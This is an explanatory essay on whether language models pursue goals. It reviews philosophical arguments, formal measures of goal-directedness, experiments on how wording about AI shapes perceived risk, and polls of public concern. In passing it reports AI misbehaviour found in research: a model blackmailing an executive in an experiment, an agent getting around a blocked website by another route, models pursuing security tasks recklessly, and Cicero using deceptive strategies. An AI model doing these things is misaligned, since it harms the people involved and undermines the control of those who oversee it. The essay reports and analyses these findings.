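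Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that explanations based on training sometimes compete with mentalistic ones. If a model outputs the sentence "I am in pain", the many descriptions of pain in its training data plausibly explain why, so the output is weak evidence that the model feels anything. They therefore defend only the modest position that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, if those terms are defined undemandingly, and they urge more caution about consciousness.

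Other replies concern the simplicity of the training objective. Hussain and colleagues discuss "Justaism", a mocking name for dismissing a system as "just" something simple without specifying what it lacks. They exempt Bender and Koller, who do specify it. They point out that one could call humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction, yet this simple criterion produced creatures who do mathematics. They suggest that a model could acquire goals during pretraining because having them helps it predict. For example, it might represent the aims of the people who wrote its training text and use these in its predictions. That is possible, but using someone's aims to predict what they will say isn't the same as having those aims.

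Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue instead that later training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. On this view, WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never optimised it for lubricating. Language models are more like Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete account of a model's function. But Play-Doh has a function and no goals, so the argument supports a teleological explanation of language models but not a mentalistic one.

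### Brains are "just" neurons firing

Many of these replies rely on a comparison with people, as Adleberg's argument about consciousness did. If "it only predicts tokens" ruled out goals, "it is only neurons firing" should rule them out in humans. Since humans do have goals, a true mechanistic description can't rule them out by itself. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues conclude that critics must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why it applies only to language models.

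Alexander takes the comparison further by citing predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by constantly predicting what its senses will register next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. He argues that a person is a predictor of sense data on the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor, and that an AI may also be working through a sum on the level where a person does. He thinks calling only the AI a predictor confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system now computes.

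His example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. Researchers found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a curve winding through six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such curves, a method nobody could have inferred from the training objective.

Predictive coding remains a theory, and Alexander admits that the parallel isn't exact. But the comparison between tokens and neurons doesn't depend on it.

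The comparison removes an objection, but it doesn't show that language models have goals. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is also a next-token predictor, and assuming it wants something would hardly help us predict its suggestions. Likewise, livers are made of cells, just as people who plan journeys are. We attribute goals to people because of how they behave when circumstances change, and we need comparable evidence for a language model.

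Critics can also accept the comparison but point to differences between brains and models. For example, people have bodies with needs, and they learn language by talking to others. These differences may matter for consciousness or for understanding words, but it is harder to see why they should matter for goal-directedness. Deep Blue had no body and learned no language, yet Kasparov beat it in 1996 by working out its priorities.

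### When a mechanism should count against a goal

Sometimes learning how a machine works should make us attribute less to it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searches each message for a keyword and fills in a template attached to that keyword. If someone mentions their mother, it may answer, "Tell me more about your family." If it finds no keyword, it may say, "Please go on." People readily overestimate what chatbots know and can do. Petersen and Almor note that Hofstadter named this tendency the ELIZA effect.

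Someone who thinks ELIZA wants to understand them should change their mind after reading its script. The script would produce the same sympathetic replies without any such wish, so it is an alternative explanation for the replies rather than the means by which ELIZA pursues a goal. The script also lets us predict the program's mistakes. If a user writes, "I'd rather not discuss my mother," a listener who wanted to understand would change the subject, while ELIZA may ask about the user's family.

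This suggests testing any mechanistic description by checking whether it predicts failure in some case where attributing a goal predicts success. If it does, we can try that case and see which prediction is right. Otherwise, the description gives us no reason to attribute less agency to the system. The table applies this test to four descriptions.

| Description | Test case | Prediction from the mechanism | Prediction from a goal | Result |
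|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA matches keywords | A user asks not to discuss her mother | A question about her family | A change of subject | Favours the mechanism |
| A model repeats the answer to a familiar riddle | A changed version of the riddle | The old answer | The new answer | Favoured the mechanism in some models |
| A model improvises its rhymes | Researchers suppress "rabbit" before the line begins | The same words up to the rhyme | Different words leading to another rhyme | Favoured the goal in Claude |
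| A model predicts the next token | Any | None | Success | No test |

The riddle in the second row is about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son", although the boy's father has just died in a crash. The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died. The models seem to have matched a familiar question to a familiar answer, which should lower our confidence that they were trying to solve the puzzle. We can't infer from this whether they pursue goals in other tasks.

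A failure can also have a cause unrelated to goals or reasoning. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make comparable errors, and we don't conclude that they never try to answer questions correctly. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

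We also need to interpret success carefully. If the test case closely resembles something in the training data, a model can pass by repeating what it has learned, as the table of directions could for any street it lists. We also learn nothing from the test if we choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, since some goal will fit almost anything a system does. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to make such comparisons precise, but an informal test can also avoid this mistake if we specify the goal first. Before closing the bridge, we would have to state our hypothesis that the program aims to get people to the station, so that directions leading anywhere else would count against that hypothesis.

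## Do descriptions of AI as mere machinery lower perceived risk?

If a description leads people to overlook a system's goals, the mistake matters most when it also makes them think the system is safe. The worry about phrases such as "just next-token prediction" is that a mechanical description makes people attribute less agency to an AI system, and that people who attribute less agency to the system think it less dangerous. The main experiments test only parts of this claim.

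Describing AI as machinery could fail to lower perceived risk in either of two ways. People can learn how a system works and still attribute about as much mind to it, as viewers of Chen and colleagues' machine video did. People can also fear something they think has no goals, such as a landmine or a nuclear reactor.

### Two versions of the same articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording changes opinions of AI. The 815 American participants had no background in computer science. Of these, 718 read three articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. The articles used human-like wording for some readers and left it out for others.

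The researchers removed human-like wording by replacing verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and by rewriting sentences so that people used the AI as a tool instead of the AI acting by itself. For example, participants read in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

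Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 scores and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned AI teachers. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one.

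That figure depends on what counts as an effect. Hou and colleagues compared no effect with a range of possible effects, typically around half a point on a five-point scale. Their results make a difference that large very unlikely, but are still consistent with a difference of 0.1 points.

Combining the technologies also hides a possible difference between them. The table shows how much average agreement with statements about losing control changed after reading.

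| Articles | Human-like wording | Other wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | −0.29 | −0.41 | 0.12 |
| Recommendation systems | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.06 |

Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was more extreme. It included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Therefore, only the differences between groups are informative. For language models, the difference is in the direction we would expect if mechanical descriptions lowered perceived risk, but its 95% interval, roughly −0.03 to 0.27, includes zero. The Bayes factor of 1.94 in favour of no effect is too weak to establish whether there is one.

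Even if the difference is real, vocabulary may not be the cause. In the human-like version, participants read about a team trying to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". In the other version, the same team was looking for ways to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes", a phrase that is less human-like but also leaves out the danger.

The remaining 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, including one about an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower and the effectiveness of safety testing 0.32 points lower, both on five-point scales. The evidence for both changes was strong, so one sitting is enough to shift some opinions. Hou and colleagues found no clear change in this group's fear of losing control, but they were comparing the group's score with its own starting score. That score fell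 by 0.14 points, less than in any other group, and the later statements were harder to agree with, so the articles may well have increased this fear.

The experiment tested vocabulary, not mechanistic explanation. Both versions of the language-model articles explained neural networks and training, so both groups read about the same mechanisms. Hou and colleagues didn't ask how much agency participants attributed to AI. The closest measure was a writing task in which participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The wording of the language-model articles made no difference to how many human-like phrases participants used, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no effect.

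### An assistant that sets its own goals

The second step, from agency to danger, has more support. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

Some participants read that Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze blew in, it abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, or able to sense and feel. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient version felt nothing. Participants then rated how harmful AI may be to people, including future generations.

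| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No significant effect |

The autonomy figures for the last two experiments were converted from the reported F statistics. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was smallest, and only just significant (p = 0.043), in the largest experiment.

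Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm only in the experiment where participants read nothing about its autonomy. Those participants also saw the sentient Corion as far more autonomous than the non-sentient one (d = 1.64). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may have felt threatened by the autonomy they had inferred. In the later experiments, the descriptions stated whether Corion was autonomous, so participants had less to infer. This pattern fits the idea that people fear an AI more for acting independently than for having feelings.

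However, these experiments changed the facts about Corion, not just how they were described. An assistant that can turn itself on and drop its assigned task is harder to control than one that can't. Participants who found the first kind more threatening were responding to relevant information, and they might have responded the same way to a technical account of the same behaviour.

Perceived harm also changed much less than perceived autonomy. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's perceived autonomy by 63 points on a 100-point scale, but perceived harm by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. If the two changed in proportion, a mechanical description that lowered perceived autonomy by 10 points would lower perceived harm by less than 0.1 points. The effect could be larger for a particular system, because participants rated the danger of AI in general, not of Corion.

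Perceived danger doesn't necessarily affect policy views either. People who saw more harm in AI supported bans on advanced AI more strongly (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58), but describing Corion as autonomous never changed that support. The bans may have been a poor match for the story, since one concerned AI-enhanced humans.

Seeming human-like is different from seeming autonomous, and its effect on perceived risk is less predictable. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of chatbots that support decisions such as financial investments, notes that in earlier research by Kim and McGill, human-like qualities raised perceived risk for some people and lowered it for others. One possible reason is that people may trust an adviser more when it seems human, so describing it as a machine could make its advice seem riskier.

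### Public concern about AI

Americans are worried about AI, although many people dismiss language models as mere predictors. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

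According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and was again 52% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

These polls show that describing AI as mere machinery hasn't prevented widespread concern, but not whether it has reduced concern, because nobody knows how worried people would be without such descriptions. The polls also don't record which descriptions of AI each person has heard or believes. Even if people who call AI "just autocomplete" turned out to be less worried, they might have chosen the phrase because they were already unworried.

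Many other things also affect concern about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% and 44%). Mechanical descriptions can't easily explain that split unless the two groups heard very different ones or responded to them very differently.

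People can also worry about AI without attributing agency to it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone in the first group might regard AI as a powerful tool with no goals of its own. The question about survival also concerned future systems, so a person could think that today's models only predict text and still fear later ones. Whether people worry too much or too little is a separate question that depends on how dangerous AI actually is.

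### Advice on how to describe AI

Some policy writers want less human-like language about AI, mainly to keep responsibility with people. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, argues that phrases such as "AI makes a decision" obscure the people who chose the system's data, objectives and thresholds. It recommends operational verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", and reserves "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that laws name the companies involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could specify which contractor uses which face-matching program and who developed it.

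Part of this argument is a psychological prediction, and the evidence for it is weak. The commentary draws on research showing that human-like design can increase trust and reliance, but it cites no test of whether wording shifts blame. Hou and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rank how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were. For articles about language models, the data were about five times as likely if wording had no effect on the developer's ranking as if it had one. Petersen and Almor's students likewise held a chatbot about equally responsible whether the story presented it as an agent or an instrument.

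The rest of the argument doesn't depend on what ordinary readers infer. A regulator can check a system against a contract that specifies the images and the acceptable error rate, but not against one that says the system can "see an apple." Naming a contractor in a law can create a duty even if no voter's opinion changes.

The opposite fear is that operational wording hides the pursuit of goals. Suppose an official reads that an AI agent "outputs commands" to complete a task. The official may not think to ask what the agent will do if someone blocks its usual method, but would expect it to look for another way if told that it is trying to complete the task. This point about prediction is sound, and it is why Dennett recommended the intentional stance towards chess computers.

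But there is little evidence that operational wording makes people complacent. Pauketat and colleagues showed that people see more danger when they learn that an AI sets its own goals, so leaving out that fact could make them see less. That effect would come from missing information, which a writer can supply in operational language. The articles that Hou and colleagues edited had no large effect on fear of losing control. This is evidence against the concern about complacency, much as the responsibility rankings are evidence against the worry about blame. However, both results come from single sittings, and years of exposure to one kind of wording might have more influence.

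Despite their slogans, the two sides can agree on some ways of describing AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends describing AI systems with concepts based on how they are organised and what they have demonstrably done. Brookings approves verbs such as "optimize", which indicates what a system's behaviour is directed towards without implying that it has feelings. An incident report could likewise name the company and record that its agent found another route to a blocked website in 8 of 10 tests. Regulators would then know whom to hold responsible and that blocking one more route might not stop the agent.

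## Do people see too little goal-directedness in capable AI systems?

People under-attribute goal-directedness to an AI system if they see less of it than a stated standard of evidence supports. Without such a standard, critics who say people see too little are only saying that they themselves see more. Researchers have proposed two formal standards, both based on Dennett's idea of judging a goal by how well it predicts what a system does.

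### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of model of the same behaviour. A device model lists how the system responds to each input. An agent model states what the system is trying to achieve and works out its responses from that. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given the behaviour) = A / (A + D),

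where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent model and D is its probability under the device model.

Suppose a mouse reaches a junction ten times, with cheese placed at random on the left or the right, and goes towards the cheese eight times. An agent model in which the mouse heads for cheese 80% of the time gives this sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067. A device model in which the mouse turns at random gives it 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.0067 / (0.0067 + 0.00098), or about 0.87.

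This calculation is biased toward the agent model because we chose 80% after seeing what the mouse did. Averaging over all possible error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, would lower the answer to about 0.67.

They tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four balloons. Each agent model aimed for one of the balloons, while the device models responded only to the square in front of the triangle and its last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach by accident. The device explanation was more probable for a triangle that ran in circles and for one that turned whenever it met a wall, though an observer might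 be tempted to say that the second triangle wanted to avoid walls.

Whether a system seems to be an agent or a device depends on which models the observer considers. A device model with the rule "turn towards the smell of cheese" would predict the movements of a mouse looking for cheese just as well as an agent model would. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at this temperature". They contrast it with the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing its reactions would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. By this standard, a language model isn't a device just because it only reacts to the text it receives.

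### How much evidence a goal needs

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision between n options, it is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)].

Here p(action) is the probability that the goal gives to the action the system actually took:

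p(action) = e^(β × utility of that action) / the sum of e^(β × utility) over all the options.

The parameter β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is zero, the system chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the best option. The procedure keeps whichever β best predicts the behaviour, so a system that makes mistakes can still count as goal-directed. "Maximum entropy" means that the modelled behaviour is as random as possible for each level of success.

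The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which makes the model predict 80% too. The average of log p(action) is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The average for a random guess is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
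| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes near the cheese is no more likely to be moving at random than one that always finds it, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

The score measures evidence per decision. Over ten decisions, a mouse at 80% provides about 1.93 units of evidence, and e^1.93 is about 6.9, the ratio of the two probabilities in the first calculation (0.0067 and 0.00098). Over thirty decisions, the odds against random movement would exceed 300 to 1.

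A system scores lower for goal-directedness when its goal is easier to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area on a grid from one square to several. The system still took the best route, but its score fell because more ways of moving would have succeeded.

The measure also depends on which outcomes researchers examine. If the outcome is the system's own output, any program that always responds the same way looks perfectly goal-directed towards producing that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that applying the measure to the text a language model writes wouldn't be very informative. If researchers examine the wrong outcome, a system that is strongly directed towards a different one may score close to zero. A low score therefore can't show that people see too much goal-directedness in a system, although a high score can show that they see too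 little.

### What language models do with a task

A system that tries hard and fails may look aimless on either measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random actions).

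In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes with an imprecise tool. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to build 17-centimetre towers but builds 16.5-centimetre ones, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.75. The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it on measuring alone.

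In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap between its abilities and its performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities.

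A model can score below 1 and still have a goal, just as a student can skim the set reading and still want to pass. The models tested are also old by now. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they kept making up the environment's replies.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a newer but small model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved across a grid towards a goal square. It chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. We would expect this if the model was responding to the goal's position and not following a habit such as drifting to the right.

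When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Given two equally short routes, it chose the one with a key on it about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. These moves could be sensible steps based on poor information. However, the model can only move in four directions, so some mistakes would look correct on almost any map. The model's moves also changed only when the researchers altered its internal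 activity in every layer at once. The researchers therefore haven't established that the maps guide the moves.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reports that the best public models have an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR measures ability rather than effort, but the two are hard to separate in tasks this long. Very few sequences of actions produce a working program, so by MacDermott and colleagues' reasoning, finishing one is strong evidence that the system was pursuing that goal. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also reported that its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly in some security tests.

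### Assigned tasks and lasting goals

In all of these cases, a person gave the system its task. A taxi driver who finds an ingenious route to the airport is pursuing a goal, but the passenger chose the destination, and the driver would go just as readily to the station. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but whose objectives come from human design and use. Most of the evidence from current models fits that description.

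To show that a system has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would need to find it bringing about the same outcome across unrelated tasks, even when this makes it do those tasks somewhat worse. Everitt and colleagues didn't look for this, but they mention that developers may train models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring blocks too soon may have a background goal of that sort. A model was also drawn to the useless key without being told to collect it, though this looks more like a habit than a goal.

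Intermediate steps make lasting goals harder to identify. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some earlier step, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. Suppose an agent can finish a job only by obtaining a password. Its behaviour on that job will suggest that it wants the password, but won't show whether it would look for passwords when no job required one.

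People can therefore make opposite mistakes about the same system. One person may wrongly expect an agent to give up when its first method fails, while another may wrongly expect it to carry on after its task is over.

### What people attribute to AI

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw half of them, with a picture and a two-sentence description. The agency score averaged two ratings from 0 to 100, one for making plans and working towards goals and one for self-control.

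The highest-rated AI was Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, with 39 points. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from that of a chicken (the lowest-rated animal) or a human toddler. Participants rated every AI below an ant. ChatGPT ranked roughly in the middle of the AI systems, and a robotic puppy called Jennie scored lowest, with 22.

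These ratings are more surprising given the descriptions of the systems. Participants read that Cicero can negotiate and use deceptive strategies to compete with the best human players, and that another program, AgentGPT, achieves complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks. They still rated AgentGPT as having about as much agency as a chicken. Either they didn't believe the description, or they took the question about agency to be about more than completing tasks.

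Low agency scores may partly reflect a question about self-control. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to what extent generative AI systems can "make plans and work towards goals", and averaged the answer with one about self-control. The reported reliability of this average, 0.60, implies that the two answers correlated at only about 0.43, so a person who gives AI a low agency score may still think it plans well. For example, someone could reasonably rate a chatbot that follows almost any instruction high on working towards goals and low on self-control.

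### Why a low rating may not be an error

Nobody has worked out how a rating of 39 out of 100 compares with a score on either formal measure. MEG has no fixed maximum, because a larger decision problem gives a system more opportunity to show evidence of a goal, but a person rating 13 entities in a row probably treats an adult human as the top of the scale. Cicero could steer very reliably towards winning at Diplomacy and still deserve a low rating from someone thinking of everything that people plan, from meals to careers. Orseau and colleagues suggested checking whether their calculations match human judgments, but didn't do so.

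People could also be wrong in different directions about planning and feeling. Ladak and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but most people in Colombatto and Fleming's survey gave it some chance of being conscious. If those people are mistaken, they attribute too much feeling to it, and some may also attribute too little planning. Combining planning and feeling into a single score for "mind" would hide both errors.

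Some theorists expect people to see too many agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Justin Barrett's proposal that evolution made us quick to detect agents because missing a predator is more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one. Fluent conversation may trigger this tendency more than patient work on a software bug does. If so, people might overestimate goal-directedness in a friendly chatbot and underestimate it in an agent that works unseen, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

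Experts don't agree on the right answer either. Arghal and colleagues report that critics of behavioural measures think these measures fail when goals are vague, when the system is uncertain about its surroundings, or when several agents interact. The title of one critical paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), expresses the deeper worry that no standard is independent of the observer. Even Everitt and colleagues, who devised a measure of goal-directedness, accept that language models may not be best understood as agents.

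Some judgments are better than others despite these disagreements. Observers who disagree about what a goal is can still predict whether an agent will try a second method when its first one fails, and some of them will be wrong.

### Denying minds to animals

Researchers who study animals have argued about similar mistakes for more than a century. They have long warned against anthropomorphism, which is projecting human traits onto other species. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite error "anthropodenial", which is refusing in advance to accept that humans and other animals share a trait when they may.

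In *Are We in Anthropodenial?* (1997), de Waal describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, mingle with the other chimpanzees for several minutes, and then spray the visitors when they came close. Once, when de Waal pointed at her and told her he had seen her, she let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. A plan to surprise him explains this better than a simple habit rewarded by visitors' shrieks, since being seen had spoiled the plan. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how behaviour can be evidence against denying an animal's goals as well as against projecting goals onto it.

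The philosopher Cameron Buckner has identified a subtler bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation". In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), he argues that people often compare animals with an exaggerated picture of human performance, and he has since made a similar argument about artificial neural networks. People playing games collect things they don't need, and people at work cut corners, so a language model that picks up a useless key or measures a block only once may still be pursuing a goal. A fair comparison would test people on the same grid and block tasks.

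The comparison with animals has limits. De Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that they share similar mental processes inherited from a common ancestor. A language model has no ancestor in common with us, so its resemblance to us is weaker evidence of shared traits than a chimpanzee's is. But that is not a reason to assume that it has no goals.

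### Have deflationary descriptions caused errors?

The experiments on how people respond to descriptions of AI haven't shown that a deflationary description leads people to mispredict what a system will do. Most measured ratings of mind, responsibility, trust or danger, which had no correct answers. Chen and colleagues came closest by asking factual questions that did. But participants only had to decide whether to believe what a language model told them, so the task couldn't show whether they had overlooked a goal.

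A direct test would ask people to predict how often an AI agent will find another way to do a task when its usual method is blocked. Researchers could block that method in 100 trials and count how often the agent finds another. Before making their predictions, all participants would be told about the agent's task and abilities, and half would also be told that it is "just predicting the next token".

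Suppose the agent found another way in 80 trials, and the average estimate was 70 without the description and 50 with it. The description would have increased its error from 10 to 30, a clear case of under-attribution. But if the agent had found another way in only 40 trials, the same estimates would mean the description had reduced the error from 30 to 10.
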